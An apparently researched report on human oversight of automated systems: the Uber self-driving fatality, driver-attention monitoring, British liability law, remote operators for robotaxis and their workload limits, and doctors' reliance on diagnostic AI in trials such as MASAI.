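| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not infer that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

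Uber added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. After the delay, Uber let the software brake firmly only if that would prevent the crash completely. It was too late for that, so the software planned a gradual slowdown, even though firmer braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

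Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking might have helped, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sources of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, tested the same car model on a closed track, and the car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

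Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the phone 34 per cent of the time. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records did not support this. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That seems reasonable, although the Volvo experiment shows that some drivers who are watching still wait for the car to act.

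Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to catch. About five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Supervisors rarely checked the video from the cameras facing the operators, so they missed chances to catch someone using a phone. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, which gave her plenty of opportunity to become complacent.

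The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not determine legal liability.

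The legal consequences fell mostly on Vasquez. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Arizona State Law Journal, and prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

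Vasquez chose to watch the show, so it is fair to hold her partly responsible. But decades of research had shown that people monitor reliable automation badly, and Uber had made her the main protection against its software's mistakes. When the company resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away.

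### Monitoring the driver

Many cars now check whether their drivers are paying attention. Some measure the small forces from the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to follow the driver's eyes and head. The car usually starts with a message on the display and adds sounds if the driver doesn't respond. The European Union has required a distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026.

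A sensor on the wheel is a weak test of attention, because people can hold the wheel while thinking about something else. One driver in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to show that his or her hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching off Tesla's Autopilot. Another said that after he or she forgot to nudge the wheel during a phone call, the car beeped and then handed back control. Handing back control may discourage misuse, but it gives control to someone the car has just identified as distracted. It would be safer for the car to keep steering while it slows down and stops.

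Reminders change what drivers do. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. Warnings that escalated beyond the first reminder fell by 64 per cent after the first week. The drivers had learned how to keep the warnings from escalating, but this doesn't show that they paid more attention to the road.

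The benefit of keeping hands on the wheel seems to depend on what goes wrong. It made no clear difference in the Volvo experiment, where drivers had to recognise an obstacle ahead, which they couldn't feel through the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Robert Llaneras and colleagues in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers can feel such a drift through the wheel, and more of them intervened successfully when the car responded to ignored reminders by requiring them to hold it.

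Driver monitoring can also support a person who is driving. De Winter and colleagues gave 91 participants a distracting visual task in a driving simulator. Some supervised automation, some drove with backup automation that took over only when they were distracted, and some drove without automation. Those who supervised were more distracted and more often failed to respond to hazards than the other two groups. The backup worked best when it used information about the traffic as well as the driver's eyes, because it made fewer unnecessary interventions without making driving less safe. The researchers called this evidence preliminary, but it supports having the person drive while the machine monitors for rare lapses.

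### Sharing control or trading it

The backup design raises a broader question about whether the person and the car should share control, with both working on the same task at once, or trade control, with one doing the task while the other waits or watches. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate the two options in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*.

The debate focuses on a form of shared control in which the driver feels the car's guidance through the steering wheel. If the car starts to turn left, the wheel pulls gently left, and the driver can follow or resist it. The driver and the car can also divide control differently for each part of the driving. For example, a driver might share the steering but leave the speed entirely to adaptive cruise control.

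Supporters of shared control argue that drivers who keep steering don't have to rebuild their understanding of the road when the automation reaches its limit, and that they can feel a mistake as it begins. Linked side-sticks similarly let airline pilots feel each other's inputs. But de Winter and Dodou argued in 2011 that shared control improves driving very little compared with manual control. Supporters reply that it is meant to help people catch the automation's errors, so small gains in routine driving don't count against it.

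Trading control can make sense because a machine sometimes does a task better alone. Automatic emergency braking, for example, takes control only when a crash is close and the driver hasn't acted. In Tempe, where the driver was looking at a phone, it would have been more useful than gentle guidance. Trading control is much riskier when the person has to take over if the machine fails.

de Winter and colleagues end by agreeing that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones. A quiet motorway might therefore suit full automation with an early request to take over, while a busy road with faded markings might suit shared steering. Few experiments have compared the two directly, so this is a sensible starting point for a designer but not yet a tested rule.

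The Volvo experiment doesn't settle the question, because holding a wheel that steers itself is not shared control. But Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers may steer more often and trust the car less if it keeps to its lane less precisely. A carmaker might therefore make supervision safer by making the automation feel less complete, although customers may not want to pay for that.

### Who is liable under British law

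Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility according to the person's role. Regulators may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives. The user-in-charge is a person in the car who is in a position to take control but isn't driving.

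| Situation | Who answers for how the car drives |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance is on, even if it is hands-free | The driver |
| An authorised self-driving feature is on | The company |
| The car has asked the user to take over, and the time allowed has not run out | The company |
| The user has taken control, or the time allowed has run out | The user, as the driver |

While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for most driving offences, such as speeding or careless driving. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the car's authorisation, but the company doesn't commit the speeding offence in the user's place. Withholding safety information from regulators is a crime, and senior managers can be personally liable.

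Compensation is covered separately by a 2018 law, which the new Act amends. The insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove that the software was defective.

The handover is the hardest part to get right. The Act requires the car to give the user enough time to take over, and to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. Regulators should base that time on how long slower drivers need to regain awareness. If they base it on how soon drivers first use the controls, responsibility could pass to someone who has touched the wheel but doesn't yet understand the traffic.

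The Act also leaves supervisors responsible for the driving. British test operators in Vasquez's position and drivers of level 2 cars would not have the immunity, because they have to monitor the road. The Act makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could lead people to think the car drives itself. That should reduce confusion, but more than a quarter of the drivers in the Volvo experiment crashed even though they had accurate information.

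Most of these rules need further regulations before they take effect. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027 and brought forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services to spring 2026. On that timetable, people using automation in their own cars are still legally the drivers in December 2026, however much of the driving the car does.

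## Remote operators who supervise many vehicles at once

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so when its software can't work out what to do, it sends a request to an operator in a control centre, often in another city. The operator sees the street through the car's cameras, a fraction of a second late, and can't feel the car's motion or lean over to see past a parked lorry. A remote operator may have only seconds to understand an unfamiliar street before answering and moving on to another car, whereas an air traffic controller follows the same sector for hours.

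The operator needs to know why the car requested help, what the cameras may be missing and how old the images are. The control centre's supervisor needs to know how many cars are waiting and whether enough operators are free to help them.

### Remote driving and remote advice

In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link, and any delay in the link adds to the operator's reaction time. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels about four metres in that time.

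In remote advice, the car's software keeps control. The operator answers a question or suggests a path, and the software determines whether and how to follow it. This partly reverses the ten-step scale, on which the computer recommends and the person decides. For example, Motional's robotaxis may stop at an unusual traffic control and send the operator a proposed plan. The operator can approve it or suggest another, but the car won't carry out either plan if it detects something in the way.

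Aurora (2026) and six other American companies described their arrangements in letters to Markey, and some gave his staff further figures.

| Company | Where its operators work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | No figure |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
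| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | No figure |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla's operators may take control only as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. An operator can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

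Markey's office criticised Waymo for using operators in the Philippines, partly because of the longer delay. But an operator giving advice needs seconds to read the scene, so an extra tenth of a second matters little unless the street is changing quickly. The office also objected that these operators hold Philippine driving licences instead of American ones. This seems more serious, because good advice depends on knowing the local rules. Waymo says it trains the operators in those rules.

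All seven companies said their software would reject unsafe advice, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited a case that casts doubt on this. The NTSB found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an operator gave the car incorrect information. Software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect an obstacle there, but it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer when it requested help because it couldn't interpret the scene.

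### How many vehicles one person can handle

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate effectively. Suppose a vehicle runs unattended for NT seconds before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and then needs IT seconds of attention. Each cycle lasts NT + IT seconds, so the vehicle takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time. The operator has no time left when these shares add up to 1, which gives a ceiling of:

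(NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If neglect time (NT) is 110 seconds and interaction time (IT) is 10 seconds, each vehicle needs 10 seconds of attention in every 120, and the ceiling is 12 vehicles. An operator could reach it only by working without a pause, and only if the vehicles needed help in perfect rotation. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, the operator could handle only eight vehicles.

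Cummings and Mitchell added the time vehicles spend waiting, either because the operator is busy with another vehicle or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. If a vehicle waits WT seconds, the ceiling becomes:

NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With a wait of 12 seconds, this gives 110/22 + 1, or 6 vehicles. A short wait has halved the ceiling.

The researchers present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. Even as a limit it needs care, because adding vehicles lengthens the queue, so a wait measured with four vehicles may be much too short for twelve.

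To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack ground targets. Three people used each of four versions of the software. Waits averaged 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem and 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone. In the busier sessions, including the waits lowered the estimated ceiling by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software version.

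The 36 per cent drop came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the experiment gives designers good reason to worry about problems that operators don't notice, as well as queues.

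Robotaxi companies reduce the first kind of wait by having the car request help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's operators don't continuously monitor any vehicle and only respond to requests. This works as long as the software detects when it needs help. The operator also begins each request knowing nothing about what led up to it. Olsen and Goodrich thought that the effort to understand each new robot's situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became.

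### When every car asks at once

The formula assumes that vehicles need help independently. If all 12 vehicles in the example need help at the same moment, the last one waits 110 seconds for the operator, and the average wait is 55 seconds. Putting that average into the formula lowers the maximum to two vehicles.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sends an operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions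 that day, but they sent so many of these requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That figure doesn't show how many cars were stuck because no operator had answered them. Waymo told California's regulator that, without an expert review of each stoppage, one can't always be certain that a car needed the operator's help to proceed.

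The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand during the worst of the power cut. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car as a separate request can't easily show operators which cars those are.

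Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution when one car meets a broken traffic light, but when hundreds of cars did so, it helped cause the blockage. Hiring more operators would help, but a company would need a great many to cover a rare emergency. The company could also let an operator answer once for a whole district, and have cars leave the traffic lane before they wait. The cars would need to be able to leave the lane without a connection, since the event that causes the requests may also bring down the network.

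### What the companies disclose

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 operators on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of its operators worked in the Philippines. The company keeps its official staffing ratio secret. The rough figure of 43 vehicles per operator does not measure fan-out, because some cars are off the road and requests go to any available operator with the right training.

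By the same formula, if each request took 10 seconds and operators were busy 70 per cent of the time, each of the 43 cars could request help at most about once every ten minutes. Nobody outside Waymo can check whether its cars exceed that rate, because Waymo and the other six companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help.

Several companies cited trade secrets. Waymo did say that requests per mile had fallen materially and that its software resolves the vast majority before an operator answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. This suggests that its software has become better at avoiding these obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

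Missy Cummings, who developed the waiting-time formula with Mitchell, is now a professor at George Mason University. In Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, she argues that companies hide the request rates because the figures would show how limited their systems are. That may be too harsh on a company whose cars mostly request confirmation for something they could do without it. But a regulator can't judge whether a company has enough operators without knowing how often cars request help, how long each answer takes and how long cars wait in the busiest hour.

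Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo certifies operators separately for each type of request and reserves collisions and other complex emergencies for a US-based team.

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that, after the power cut, Cummings called for regulating how robotaxi companies use remote operators. California already has training requirements for remote operators, and Zoox told Markey it follows them.

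The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, has pressed Waymo for more information. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a January 2026 meeting, the company declined to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, again citing trade secrets. It later released stoppage data. According to a CPUC letter (2026), staff considering a separate Waymo request asked how the company would keep riders safe during disruptions, and Waymo sent its procedures in May. Written procedures are a start, but a simulated power cut with the usual number of operators on duty would be a better test.

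### Monitoring vehicles on the ground and in the air

Some future operators may have to monitor drones as well as cars. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared monitoring the two in a simulator study at Cranfield University in England. The 18 participants, all postgraduates or research staff, monitored one vehicle at a time. After about ten seconds, a sound marked the start of a hazard, and up to three other vehicles closed in. Participants then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order.

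Participants did this with camera views, with a vibrating vest while the screens were off, and with both. The vest gave haptic cues, or information through touch. A vibration on the back showed the direction of a hazard, and in the drone task a vibration on the chest or abdomen showed whether the hazard was above or below. After each trial, participants rated their own awareness and workload. The table gives the average scores.

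| Display | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

People felt less aware and had a higher workload when they monitored the drone. The vest raised overall awareness scores, with or without the cameras, and had no significant effect on workload. Only the vest and cameras together significantly improved people's ratings of how well they understood the situation, compared with cameras alone. The vest appeared to help more with the drone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

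The drone task was also harder for reasons that had little to do with flying. Hazards could come from 14 positions instead of 8, and participants had to combine vibrations from the front and back of the vest. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from monitoring an aircraft.

Self-rated awareness is also a weak guide to what people know. The score adds people's ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts how demanding they found the situation. Someone who finds the task easy can therefore score high despite missing a hazard. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which such ratings were more closely related to confidence, while questions asked during a pause in the task captured accurate knowledge. Wang and colleagues' own participants described the hazards after every trial, but the study analyzed the ratings and not whether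 those descriptions were correct.

The simulation also had the location of every hazard, so the vest could always vibrate in the right place. A real vest would depend on the vehicle's sensors. If they missed a hazard, the vest would not vibrate, and the operator might take that as a sign of safety. Researchers could test this by leaving out some vibrations and counting the hazards operators miss. They would also need to give each operator several vehicles, because an operator who feels a vibration must then work out which vehicle it refers to.

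## Doctors who diagnose with an AI system

A radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, can stop and think without endangering the patient, because the image doesn't change and the answer can usually wait for hours or days. A scan for bleeding in the brain is more urgent, but the doctor still normally has minutes. Unlike the crew of a stalling aircraft, a doctor who is unsure often has time to order another test or ask a colleague.

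Doctors can also judge each case separately. When an air traffic controller turns one aircraft, another may have to turn too, but a decision about one woman's mammogram doesn't affect the next woman's. A hospital can therefore divide the work by case as well as by stage, for instance by sending suspicious mammograms to two doctors and the rest to one. The doctor can also form an opinion before seeing the machine's result, whereas a nurse answering an alarm often learns of the problem from the machine.

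The doctor reading the image needs to know the patient's history, what information the AI had and whether anyone else will check the case. The department head needs to know how often the AI and the doctors are wrong over thousands of cases, because an AI that has begun to fail may look normal in any single case.

Most experience of diagnosing with AI so far comes from radiology. Knowable Magazine reports that radiology accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that American regulators had cleared by early 2026.

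### One reader or two

Radiologists in a screening programme may read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but several countries have too few breast radiologists to keep this up, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI.

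In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

The AI saves readings because most examinations need only one reading instead of two. Suppose the AI gives 10 of every 100 examinations a score of 10. Standard double reading would take 200 readings. With the AI, those 10 examinations need two readings each and the other 90 need one, which makes 110 readings, or 45 per cent fewer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports an actual reduction of 44 per cent.

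The radiologists also found more cancers with AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early safety check on the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reported a clear difference in the full trial. The researchers then waited two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive.

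| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial did count fewer interval cancers, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the figures are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers set out to rule out a 20 per cent increase and narrowly did so. The result is therefore useful to short-staffed screening programmes, because it shows that halving the number of readings for most scans did no serious harm.

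The improvement in sensitivity has stronger statistical support but is harder to interpret. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without. Most of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since only 11 fewer appeared afterwards as interval cancers. If most of those 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Some would presumably have been found at the next screening, when they were larger, so earlier detection was useful. Others might never have harmed the woman, and two years of follow-up isn't enough to tell how many belong to each group.

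The score is also much better at picking out cancers found at screening than interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the software on past Norwegian examinations. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0 per cent of interval cancers. A newer version raised the figure for cancers found at screening to 93.5 per cent and left the figure for interval cancers almost unchanged. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would therefore have read the examinations of more than half of the women who later developed an interval cancer. Some of those cancers were probably invisible at the time, so a second reader wouldn't have found them either.

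MASAI tested the sorting and the on-screen marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A hospital that copied only the sorting might not get the same results.

### Where else to put the machine's opinion

A hospital could instead keep both radiologists and show each of them an AI opinion on every case. This saves no readings. Two readers are useful because they tend to miss different things, but if both see the same wrong suggestion, they may make the same mistake.

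One way to avoid this is to keep the AI's opinion from the readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, in which the AI was a third reader whose results the two radiologists did not see. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a meeting where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman, even if neither reader had flagged it. AuntMinnie reported that AI alone did about as well as two radiologists, finding 246 cancers to their 250. The AI replaced only the first reading, though, because radiologists still made the recall decision at the meeting.

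Germany's screening programme has tried a third arrangement, which *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* evaluated in more than 460,000 women. The software labels examinations that look clearly normal. It initially shows no rating on the others, but if a radiologist clears one that it rates as highly suspicious, an alert prompts the radiologist to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They chose when to use it, so this comparison is weaker than MASAI's, even though the researchers adjusted for some differences. The alert is a sensible design because the radiologist sees the software's rating only when it could change the result.

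### Wrong advice and experienced doctors

All these arrangements except the hidden third reader depend on doctors noticing when the AI is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment on this in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a standard category of suspicion after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

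| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the others, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong. That group had only five people, and choosing a category one step off is a smaller mistake than missing a cancer. Even so, a hospital can't rely on seniority to protect against wrong advice.

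Time pressure made errors worse in the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). People gave in to wrong advice about as often with a time limit as without one, but their answers ended up further from the truth when time was limited. A department that uses AI to get through more cases per hour may therefore lose some of the checking it relies on. In the same experiment, professional experience again seemed to reduce people's dependence on the AI.

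Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with doctors who had completed a course on using AI and were free to ignore a chatbot's advice. They scored about 85 per cent when the advice had no errors and about 73 per cent when the researchers had planted errors in some of it.

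### Forming an opinion first

A popular remedy is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the machine's, which psychologists call a form of cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, although they disliked the versions that worked best. The participants were members of the public choosing ingredients for meals, so the experiment didn't show whether it would work for doctors.

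Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested the remedy on heart sounds. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The others were 19 doctors in training and 11 experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recordings through headphones, with a picture of the sound on a screen, and classified each recording as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

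The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. In fact, they had written its answers themselves, making 90 per cent correct in the first ten cases, 60 per cent in the next ten, 50 per cent in the third ten and none in the last ten. In those last ten cases, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

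The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block they would have done better by accepting every AI answer. In the other three blocks they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than participants had been without advice. They corrected some of the AI's mistakes and adopted others.

The researchers had predicted that deciding first would help, but there was no sign that it did. In the last block, participants who had given their own answer first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who had seen the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the gap is too uncertain to show that deciding first does harm.

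There were only two possible answers, and the AI's was always wrong in the last block, so every mistake there agreed with the AI. Participants in the deciding-first group ended up agreeing with it in nearly half the cases, although their own first answers were no less accurate than at the start. Their confidence in those first answers had fallen sooner than their trust in the AI did.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine, which fits the results. Doctors who decide before seeing the AI's answer can tell that they disagree with it, but not who is wrong, and they have good reason to give way if they believe the AI is right 96 per cent of the time. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, but when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system,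 18 said they had noticed. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, likewise found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

A real malfunction would probably look different, since it might come and go or affect only some patients, and the doctor would have a patient to examine as well as a recording. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the mismatched pictures in the last block from the effect of the wrong answers. Still, most participants missed a total failure, which should be easier to notice than a subtle fault.

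When a doctor's first opinion differs from the AI's, hospitals could refer the case to a third person or a meeting, as breast screening programmes already do when readers disagree. A hospital could also test the AI directly by regularly running 20 recordings with known diagnoses through it. An AI that was 96 per cent accurate would get about 19 right, and one that had dropped to 60 per cent would get about 12. The check would take minutes and wouldn't depend on any doctor's self-confidence.

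### Whether doctors lose their skill

Deciding first may still be worth the time because it gives doctors practice. *Chest auscultation* (Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp, 2026) recommends that doctors with AI stethoscopes compare what they hear with the machine's interpretation to maintain their own listening skills. Schlicker and colleagues also think independent judgements could help preserve skill.

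The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill from using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight possible growths on the screen as the camera moves, and in an analysis of 43 trials cited by Knowable Magazine, doctors found more growths with this help. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors perform without it at four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

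| Colonoscopies | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors were experienced, so a fall of six percentage points in a few months would be alarming if the AI caused it. Budzyń and colleagues thought continuous exposure to AI might have made the doctors less focused and motivated when they worked without it.

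Other explanations are possible, because the researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres went from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired. The last row of the table gives some support to this kind of doubt, because detection was lower after the AI arrived even when the doctors were using it, although AI usually raises detection. Perhaps the patients or the workload had changed, or the doctors had become less careful in general.

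The study is a good reason to investigate skill loss, but it is weak evidence that the loss occurs. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, keep their caseloads equal, and then have everyone work without it. The researchers should also test whether any loss disappears after a few weeks of practice. If it does, hospitals could schedule regular sessions without AI.

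How much a loss of skill would matter depends on the hospital. If the AI is always available and finds more than doctors did, patients may still gain. The harm would come when the AI breaks down, when a doctor works at a hospital without it, or when the doctor has to notice that it is wrong. A separate worry is that new doctors may never acquire the skill.

### When the AI is the better diagnostician

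Having a doctor review an AI's diagnoses makes most sense when the doctor diagnoses at least as well as the AI. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of cases where doctors did much worse than the AI. Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents challenge one another's conclusions before settling on a diagnosis. The researchers turned written cases into exercises in which the AI or a doctor starts with a short summary, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to stop. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives the results.

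| Cases | AI | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients admitted to hospital | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians could consult reference materials. Those who worked without them scored 22 per cent on the difficult cases. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* notes that specialists or whole teams normally handle such cases, and the comparison included neither. It adds that most of the performance came from the underlying model, since GPT-5 alone scored 78.9 per cent on these cases. A hospital could therefore get most of this ability from a general-purpose model.

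The emergency cases matter more for everyday medicine. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which researchers tested an OpenAI model on actual cases from a Boston emergency department. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at several points between the patient's arrival and admission.

Simple arithmetic shows why a weaker reviewer can make the result worse. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the doctor corrects, and *h* the share of its right answers that the doctor replaces with wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if:

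(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *h*

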